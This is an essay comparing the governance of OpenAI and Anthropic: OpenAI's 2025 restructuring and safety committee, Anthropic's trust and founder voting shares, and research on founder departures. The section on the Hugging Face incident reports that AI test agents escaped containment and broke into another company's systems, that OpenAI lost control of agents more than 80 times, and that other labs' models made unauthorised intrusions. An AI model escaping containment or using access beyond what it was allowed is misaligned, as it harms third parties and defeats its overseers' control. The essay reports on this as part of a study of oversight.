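OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. When it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped investors' returns. The first investors could make at most 100 times what they had put in. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which would therefore receive much of the money if AGI turned out to be more profitable than any business in history.

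In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would become a separate charity working in fields such as health care and education, with a minority shareholding and no special say over safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review two months earlier, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), this followed "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

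The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the earlier arrangements:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission or profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security, otherwise a balance |
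| Investors' returns | Capped | Caps not mentioned | No caps |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |

The restructuring gave OpenAI the ordinary share structure it wanted, one that large investors could accept. The Fletcher School notes that SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, had finalised a $41 billion investment within two months.

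### What the nonprofit lost

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the caps in exchange for a much larger ordinary stake. Outsiders can't tell whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the final caps nor the full terms of the warrant. If OpenAI becomes a large but normal company, the foundation is far better off with a 26% stake than with 2%. But if OpenAI earns a sizeable part of the world's income, the public has probably lost most of what the caps were meant to give it.

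The warrant gives the Foundation extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution. A delay of a few months would matter little over 15 years, so the warrant alone is a weak temptation. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, is a stronger one, because its value depends on the success of the commercial side the Foundation is supposed to restrain. Anthropic's trustees have no such financial interest in Anthropic.

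The Foundation also lost its right to govern AGI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market. Today the SSC can block a release as unsafe, but neither it nor the Foundation can decide that a safe AGI should serve the public rather than earn money for shareholders. The Foundation can only try to appoint directors who would make that choice.

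OpenAI's deletion of "safely" from the mission statement on its tax filings shows how it now prefers to describe itself, but probably didn't change anybody's legal duties. Willison found the deletion, and *OpenAI Report Card* treats it as a change to the nonprofit's mission. However, the agreement with California preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which is the version that binds its directors. When Jennings announced her decision, her office still described that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

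### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the fullest official text of the terms, and Delaware obtained very similar ones. The main safeguards are these:

- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must set aside "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" and consider only the mission.
- The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
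- The SSC has a contractual right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the PBC, but can attend all its board meetings.
- The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, with some exceptions, create new shares that carry votes on directors.

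The duty to consider only the mission is the most valuable of these, because it also applies to the SSC's members. They are not allowed to consider the Foundation's $200 billion stake when they decide whether to delay a model. But the duty covers only safety and security, so a decision to lobby against an AI safety law might fall outside it.

Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but both it and the shareholders can remove them. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owned 26% of the shares at the time of the restructuring, so if its shares count in the vote, the other shareholders would need about nine in ten of their own votes to remove a director it wanted to keep. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Shareholders are therefore unlikely to take control of the board this way, though a director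 who kept angering them would have reason to fear removal.

OpenAI's Charter got weaker protection. A lawyer in Jennings's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got", but OpenAI left the stop-and-assist clause out of the PBC's certificate of incorporation. According to Not For Private Gain, the clause would have to be in the certificate to be legally binding.

Neither side can end the California agreement without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it. That makes these promises much harder to drop than an internal policy, which OpenAI could rewrite quickly on its own.

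### How well OpenAI has kept its word

Not For Private Gain reviewed each term in September 2026. The table below summarises the main findings and adds later events.

| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation keeps the stock that lets it appoint directors | Kept |
| OpenAI keeps publishing the Charter | Kept, as of September |
| The SSC can delay or halt releases | Kept, and the SSC has used the power |
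| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Kept, about six weeks before the deadline |
| The PBC gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Doubtful |
| Most of the PBC's directors are independent | Depends on what "independent" means |
| The PBC reports publicly each year on its mission | No sign of a report |
| OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general regularly | Presumably kept, but the meetings are private |

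Paul Christiano's appointment met the deadline for a second separate director. On a strict reading, it may not satisfy the California text, which requires a "current" director of the Foundation to serve only there. That might have meant an existing member had to leave the PBC's board. Delaware just required two directors who don't sit on both boards, and *OpenAI Report Card*, which is severe about nearly everything else, accepts that Christiano counts.

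Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the PBC, so they supervise themselves. They must take annual training on their separate duties to each board, and the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps provide it. The other two directors can ask difficult questions but can't outvote the nine. When the deal was announced, OpenAI did not respond to a request for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

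The promise of an independent majority on the PBC's board is also weaker than it sounds, because the board decides which of its own members qualify. Altman is the only manager on the board, but its chair, Bret Taylor, runs one of OpenAI's partner companies, and the two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are substantial customers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after the agreement OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares. These ties make it harder to believe that the same people will set money aside whenever a safety question comes up, though they don't break any safety promise.

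The doubt about resources is mostly the Foundation's fault. Under the agreement, the PBC must provide what the Foundation reasonably needs free of charge, and if they disagree, the Foundation's board decides. If the SSC has no staff of its own, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation hasn't insisted on them. The Foundation also had no chief executive in September. When lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* asked Taylor whether the Foundation employed anyone on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC "ensures safety". He was right that the Foundation isn't a laboratory, but because it has the final say on safety, it needs some people who can check the PBC's claims.

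The Foundation has been more active in making grants. In an update on its plans, OpenAI said it expected the Foundation to spend at least $1 billion over a year on medical research, AI resilience and other causes.

The annual report is the simplest test of whether OpenAI is keeping its promises, and OpenAI seems to be failing it. It had published no report by September, and it is hard to find one since, although a full year had passed by 28 October. OpenAI might reply that the agreement requires reports "at least annually" and sets no date for the first. Still, publishing a report is the easiest of these promises to keep, and OpenAI could use it to answer most of the critics' questions, such as which decisions count as safety decisions and why the SSC delayed two models.

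### The SSC and the Hugging Face incident

Kolter testified that, besides the two formal delays, the SSC had many times asked for more information before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed models. The delays are evidence that the committee does more than sign papers.

The SSC faced a harder challenge in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the closed system meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. There had been warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity with the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed testing.

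The SSC's remit covers decisions like these, because it includes how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. But Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. That gap is serious because the agreement entitles the committee's chair to whatever safety information the company shares with the PBC's board, but gives him no clear right to hear about a warning that managers don't think is worth the board's time. An unpublished board resolution of September 2024, which defines the committee's powers, might give him that right. The directors who tried to remove Altman in 2023 also depended on what managers chose to tell them.

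OpenAI said afterwards that the SSC would oversee its investigation. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it imposed further restrictions after tests suggested that Astra, a model it has since released, might have advanced hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the computing power for Astra-class models fell by about 59% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the drop. So OpenAI gave something up for safety, but less than the 59% figure suggests. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes the company's aim in similar terms: "The point is not to stop progress". It is unclear whether the SSC asked for any of these measures.

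Outsiders can't fairly conclude that the SSC failed in July, since it may have known nothing about what was happening. But its best-known power is to stop a release, and these models did the damage before OpenAI had released them. To prevent a repeat, the SSC would need to monitor the company's internal work week to week, which a few part-time directors can't do without staff.

### Two lawsuits

Musk lost his case against OpenAI in May 2026 because he sued too late, so the outcome did not settle whether its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. It also left OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general unchanged. Under its terms, the California agreement does not affect anyone's rights in other litigation.

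With Musk's claims gone, the attorneys general are best placed to hold OpenAI to its promises. When California Attorney General Bonta accepted the restructuring, he said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure "safety will be prioritized". On 16 November 2026, he sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face incident.

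In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of "prioritizing growth and rapid development over safety and accountability". He alleges that it tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give his investigators detailed information about these incidents. No court has yet decided whether he is right. But OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep his office informed about its operations in regular meetings, and those meetings have evidently not given him the information he needed.

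OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major lab had identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. He has a point about the other labs, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems without permission. Not For Private Gain still calls OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This could supply some of the independent scrutiny the SSC lacks, but OpenAI set the scheme up voluntarily and could presumably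 end it.

Bonta brought his case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that were never nonprofits. The court may therefore not rule on whether the directors honoured their duty to consider only the mission. That duty would be hard to enforce anyway, because its scope is unpublished and Bonta would have to prove what the directors were thinking.

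Critics of the restructuring disagree about how much it preserved. Not For Private Gain calls it a major loss for the public, but thinks the surviving safety powers are worth defending and wants the Foundation to use them. *OpenAI Report Card* argues that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit with two nearly identical boards. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a legal study of the leading AI companies, finds that all of them resolve conflicts between mission and profit "in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal form.

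The record so far best fits the view in Not For Private Gain. A committee of the nonprofit has delayed models, which would be odd if the legal form made no difference. Lévesque could answer that the delays may have been too short to cost OpenAI anything.

### Would the Foundation's powers survive a listing?

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In September, Altman ruled out listing that year, telling Fortune that there was "a lot of stuff to do", including what safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). That can't be the whole explanation, since Dina (2026) had reported in June, weeks before the Hugging Face incident became public, that OpenAI was considering a delay because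 Altman was holding out for a higher valuation (*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*).

By 1 December OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but found less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Investors tend to ask for more control when a company finds it harder to raise money.

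A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the PBC can't weaken the Foundation's special stock without its approval. But new shares would dilute the Foundation's 26% stake, making it easier for other shareholders to assemble the two-thirds they need to dismiss a director. The SSC's right of approval is less secure, because it depends on an unpublished contract between the Foundation and the PBC, which they could amend before a listing if they sent the attorney general the changes. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's and the SSC's powers would continue. If OpenAI lists, its public filing will have to disclose who controls the board, as Anthropic's did.

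The Foundation could also give up its control. Under the California agreement, its board decides whether to relinquish the special stock, and nine of the eleven directors also direct the company that would be freed from that control. They would have to justify the decision by their duty to the mission. They would presumably also have to give Attorney General Bonta's office at least 21 days' notice, since the agreement requires it before the Foundation consents to a change of control. The notice doesn't count until it includes all the material facts, and the office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study them. But the agreement gives Bonta no veto, so he would have to persuade a court to stop the Foundation.

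## Who would control Anthropic if its founders left?

If most of Anthropic's seven co-founders left, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have more power over the company than anyone else. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect four of the seven directors. For now, the founders control the election of the other three, and with employees' support they can block the Trust's choice for one of its four seats. These powers come from special founder and employee shares that Anthropic introduced for its stock market listing in November 2026, so nobody has yet seen how they work in a dispute.

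### How Anthropic designed the Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and created the Trust's Class T stock at the close of a funding round that year. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so shareholders have no regular vote in choosing them.

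The outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the Trust could elect only a minority of the board at first, but would gain the power to elect a majority within four years at the latest. Shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but the majority they needed to do so would grow as the Trust gained seats.

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could act against their wishes. Outsiders couldn't check this because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

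In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, examined the company's certificate of incorporation shortly before the listing and found nothing in it that let shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Any power to dismantle the Trust therefore had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Another unpublished contract, the Voting Agreement, might also restrict whom the trustees can appoint.

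The certificate required Anthropic to notify the trustees before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask the directors they had elected to oppose the action.

### A majority for 38 days

The Trust filled its seats on the board slowly, and its own membership changed almost completely in the meantime.

| Date | Trustees | Directors elected by the Trust |
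|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny and Zach Robinson | None |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | Matheny and Christiano leave | None |
| May 2024 | | Jay Kreps, a software executive |
| May 2025 | | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins | |
| February 2026 | | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft |
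| April 2026 | | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis |
| May 2026 | | Kreps leaves |
| June 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins; Bahl, Robinson and Cuéllar have left by now | One of the four seats still empty |

On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. This was more than two and a half years after it introduced the Trust, and well within the four-year limit. But Kreps stepped down on 22 May, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. According to loops, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least five months the Trust had the right to a majority, but Amodei could break a tie against its directors. The trustees could have restored the majority by filling the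 seat.

Outsiders also struggled to work out which directors the Trust had chosen. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not mention the Trust. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, at first inferred from the April announcement that the Trust had appointed Liddell, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president, as a Trust appointee. In October, loops concluded by elimination that the Trust had chosen Liddell.

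Shah is the only trustee who has served since 2023. Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, had the most experience of AI safety, but both have left. Their successors come from other fields. Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, in January, and he left within the year.

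Kingston thought this group might represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but was less sure it would do the same for the danger of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body, but "not an AI safety body". That may be a little unfair to Bernanke, who endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Also, the trustees' main job is to choose directors, which takes good judgment of people more than technical knowledge.

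Still, the trustees need to know when a director is failing. If Anthropic's managers say a new model is safe and some of the company's researchers disagree, somebody on the Trust or the board must be able to follow the argument. None of the three directors the Trust had in October was an AI researcher. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They can hire experts, but a trustee like Christiano would know which experts to ask.

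### The founders' share

Until 2026 Anthropic's founders had no extra votes. In August The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give them some, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. By September the company was asking its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The result appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October:

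| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | A full share in the company's value |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
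| F | The founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote, including on the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders' company, Founder LLC, began with seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing their 50.1%. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder would keep a say over the Class F votes even after giving away 98% of his or her own shares.

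The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. For example, if the founders are deadlocked over a proposal that 60% of the Class A votes support, it also gets 60% of the Class F votes and passes. A deadlock among the founders would therefore leave the decision to the shareholders whose influence the share was supposed to limit.

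Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The price closed at $88.91 the next day, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees from the listing and a private sale held alongside it. Its supplier Google bought about $10 billion of the stock. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers to help Anthropic pay for it, bought about $1 billion. Both now have a financial stake in Anthropic as well as influence as suppliers of its computing power.

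Anthropic warned the public that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Investors, who are used to such terms, bought the shares anyway. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. At most of those companies, though, the extra votes protect only the founders. Anthropic's new shareholders also have to accept a majority of directors whom neither they nor the founders elect.

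### The Trust's fourth director

Accounts of the Trust's power over the board seem inconsistent because one board seat has special rules. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, as does Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. But Mowshowitz, after reading the filing, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

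According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the Trust's four directors is "designated". If the Trust fills that seat, or tries to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier described the employees' special stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, which fits this rule.

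The founders are represented on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require such a committee to be independent of management, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, exempts a "controlled company". KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on the committee. She therefore has a role in vetting one of the outside trustees' choices.

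The trustees might want to give the designated seat to a researcher who thinks Anthropic should slow down, only for the committee to refuse and the employees to vote against her. The Trust would then have three directors, the same number as the founders elect. The founders and employees would have taken away the Trust's majority without choosing any of its directors. If the old tie-breaking rule still applies, the chief executive would decide any question on which the two sides disagree.

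This power is limited, because it covers one seat and the committee can't permanently reject a candidate unless the employees agree. There is also a reasonable case for it, since trustees can misjudge a candidate and employees know the company far better than five outsiders do. But most of Anthropic's staff presumably own shares or hope to, and they can win some disputes of this kind by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did to get their way in 2023.

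### One founder leaves, then four, then five

The Class F share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Because this depends on membership of Founder LLC, the example below assumes that a founder who leaves Anthropic also leaves that company. The Trust keeps its right to elect four directors throughout.

| Founders remaining | Founders who must agree to control the Class F votes | Who elects the other three directors |
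|---|---|---|
| Seven | Four | The founders |
| Six | Four | The founders |
| Three | Two | The founders |
| Two | Both, for up to 90 days, after which the share ends | Class A shareholders, once the share has ended |

Little would change if one founder left, even Dario Amodei. The other six would still control 50.1% of the general vote, though they could now split three to three. The board would choose Amodei's successor as chief executive. If the Trust had filled all four of its board seats, its directors could make that choice, probably their most important so far, without the founders' support.

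The founders' control would be most concentrated after four departures. Three founders would remain, the minimum needed to keep the share in force, and any two of them could cast 50.1% of the votes in a company that investors have valued at well over a trillion dollars. If the Amodeis, who are brother and sister, were among the three, they could do this by themselves. Founder control makes most sense when seven people who know the company well check one another's judgment, and with only three left there would be very little of that checking.

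The fifth departure would start the 90-day period. If the number of remaining founders did not return to three in that time, the founders' special votes would disappear and Class A shareholders would elect the three directors outside the Trust's control. Shareholders would have to wait for those seats to come up for election, because the board would at the same time divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once used staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers, but that most large American companies have since dropped them.

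The Trust would then be the only holder of a special right to elect directors. It would have the final say, but its trustees would not manage the company, so Mowshowitz's reading that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left is only partly right. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice.

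To stop a dangerous release, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to intervene, or replace them with people who would, and either would be slow. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who discussed the prospectus with Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit rule in it that a decision to release a powerful but risky model must go to the board. If managers never ask the board, the trustees might first learn of the problem from news reports.

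### Who could sell Anthropic or abolish the Trust?

Under Delaware law, a company's board normally has to approve a merger before its shareholders vote on it. While the founders hold Class F, they can defeat any sale in the shareholder vote. The Trust's directors can stop one at the board if all four of their seats are filled and they vote together. If a seat is empty, they might not be able to, because the three other directors could support the sale, the chief executive could break the tie, and the founders could then approve it with their 50.1%. The tie-breaking rule may have ended with the listing, and a founder who stood to gain personally might have to recuse themselves. Even so, the trustees have a strong reason to keep all four seats filled.

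After the founders' share ended, a buyer would need approval from the board and a majority of the Class A votes. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, directors who wanted to refuse an offer could weigh the company's public purpose against the price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the contrasting example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. Anthropic's directors would still have to choose to refuse, and experts interviewed for the same article said that the company had left itself wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society.

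Earlier reports said that shareholders could abolish the Trust with an 85% majority, but it is unclear whether that figure still applies now that Anthropic has replaced its old share classes. If it does, and Class F votes count towards it like any others, neither the founders nor the other shareholders could reach it alone. The other shareholders have only 49.9% of the votes between them, and the founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the other shareholders' votes.

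On those assumptions, the founders now protect the Trust from outside investors, and that protection would end when they left. A group of investors could then, in theory, assemble 85% by themselves. That would be difficult in a listed company, where many small shareholders never vote, but it might be easier if a few large funds came to own most of the stock.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust's special Class T stock ends or changes hands. It told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that even if someone with no duty to the mission obtained the stock, directors would still have to follow the rules about the company's public benefit purpose. That protection is weak, because the new holder would choose most of the directors who interpret those rules.

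### Can the founders be trusted with the Trust?

Anthropic justifies Class F by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This argument has some merit. The critics at AI Lab Watch feared that investors would get rid of the Trust as soon as it cost them money, but outside investors can't win any general vote without the founders as long as the founders agree among themselves. The founders' votes also carry no profits, and people who have promised to give away most of their wealth have less reason than most owners to seek more.

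But the founders are also the people the Trust most needs to be able to refuse, because they run the company and will usually be the ones proposing to release a model or relax a rule. Anthropic has already relaxed rules in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The founders also have a large financial stake in the company. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Even after giving away 80%, each would have about $4 billion that depended on Anthropic's success. The main reason for having trustees is that they have no such stake.

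The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Because the trustees elect one another, turnover since 2023 has weakened the founders' direct link to them, but no public evidence shows the Trust opposing the founders on safety. The two may never have disagreed, or may have settled their differences in private. Without a public example of such a dispute, outsiders cannot count on the Trust to prevail in one.

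For now, Class F protects Anthropic's commitments against shareholders much better than the Trust protects them against the company's founders. That is tolerable if the founders are as careful as their supporters believe. But it also means the Trust may get little practice opposing management before it has to do so alone, possibly after a crisis has driven out several founders to whom the employees are still loyal.

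The trustees need almost no one else's permission to prepare for the founders' departure. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, one seat on the Trust and one of the board seats the Trust fills were still empty. If they remain open, the trustees could give the Trust seat to somebody who has worked on AI alignment. They should fill the board seat while the founders are still there to work with the new director. If that is the designated seat, the nominating committee would have to accept the trustees' choice or ask the employees to reject it, and the trustees would at least find out early whose side the employees were on.

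## How much depends on the founders themselves?

Anthropic's arrangements for its founders' departure mostly concern their votes. But founders also support a safety commitment in ways that can't be written into a charter. At OpenAI in 2023, Altman, who had the staff's trust, prevailed over directors who had the legal power. Founders can also recruit. According to Contrary Research, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had already attracted about 30 researchers from leading labs, 20 of them from OpenAI, when she announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025.

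Founders also have more authority to accept a commercial loss. If a founder delays a product for safety, investors may grumble but assume she knows her own company. A hired chief executive who did the same in his first year might seem to be failing. And founders know what their promises meant. A future head of OpenAI could read the stop-and-assist clause, but would have to guess which rivals the founders would have called "value-aligned".

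A lab has key-person dependence when its conduct would change if one or a few particular people left. Most careful labs probably start this way, but their safety commitments then last only as long as those people stay healthy, keep their jobs and don't change their minds.

### Four ways to lose a founder

Death or serious illness can remove a founder without warning. Her colleagues may still want to do what she would have done, but they can no longer ask her, and her shares may pass to heirs with different views.

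Dismissing a founder who defended a safety commitment can do more damage than a voluntary departure, because the remaining staff have seen the founder lose their job after defending it. But a board may have to dismiss a founder to protect the commitment, as OpenAI's directors believed they were doing.

A founder who resigns has time to prepare a successor. In AI, though, founders often go to a rival, and colleagues follow them.

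Outsiders are least likely to notice when a founder stays but changes his mind, because his title and votes remain the same. Musk kept control of xAI as all his co-founders left, and Hassabis once sought a board to control AGI itself but now proposes one to review models before release. A safeguard that depends on counting the founders, like Anthropic's, offers no protection if they all change their minds.

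### What happened to young technology firms

Sociologists call it imprinting when a company's early choices persist after the people who made them have left. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied this in Silicon Valley. According to course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, its researchers began with 100 young technology firms in 1994 and added more the next year, oversampling both large firms and young ones. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* gives the total as 167.

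The researchers identified five "blueprints" for employing people, which differed in what tied employees to the firm, how managers controlled the work and whom the firm hired. A "star" firm, for instance, hired elite talent and gave it challenging work, while an "autocracy" relied on pay and close supervision. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) traced how founders' blueprints shaped the way the first 100 firms in the study later managed their staff.

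*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) looked at firms whose leaders changed the employment model. More employees left after a change, and this turnover hurt the firms' performance. The departures were concentrated among the most senior employees, which suggested that "old guard disenchantment" was the main cause.

*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) compared changing a firm's blueprint with replacing a founder who was chief executive with an outsider. It measured whether firms failed, whether they listed on the stock market and how their valuations changed. Changing the blueprint was more disruptive. A new leader alone did not significantly raise the failure rate, though it slowed the growth of the firm's value for a while, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007). Firms that changed the founder's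 blueprint were three times as likely to fail as firms that kept it, according to a listing for *When (Organizational) Change Hurts* (Hsu, Baron and colleagues).

This is mildly encouraging for a lab that expects to lose its founders, since it suggests that a company can replace them if it keeps the same way of working. But the project studied how firms treated employees, not whether they kept promises to the public. A lab could scrap its safety tests, go public at a record price and still count as a success on all of these measures. The finding about senior staff applies best to safety commitments, because senior staff are the most likely to remember why a promise was made.

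Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a firm already in trouble is more likely to change its blueprint or its leader. Two later studies of founders work around this problem, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) studies start-ups backed by venture capital. In a simple comparison, those that replaced their founders did worse. The paper then uses changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which made outside executives easier or harder to hire for reasons unrelated to any one start-up, and finds that replacing a founder improved performance. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2013) uses the deaths of more than 500 entrepreneurs and finds large, lasting damage to their firms, especially when the founder was highly educated.

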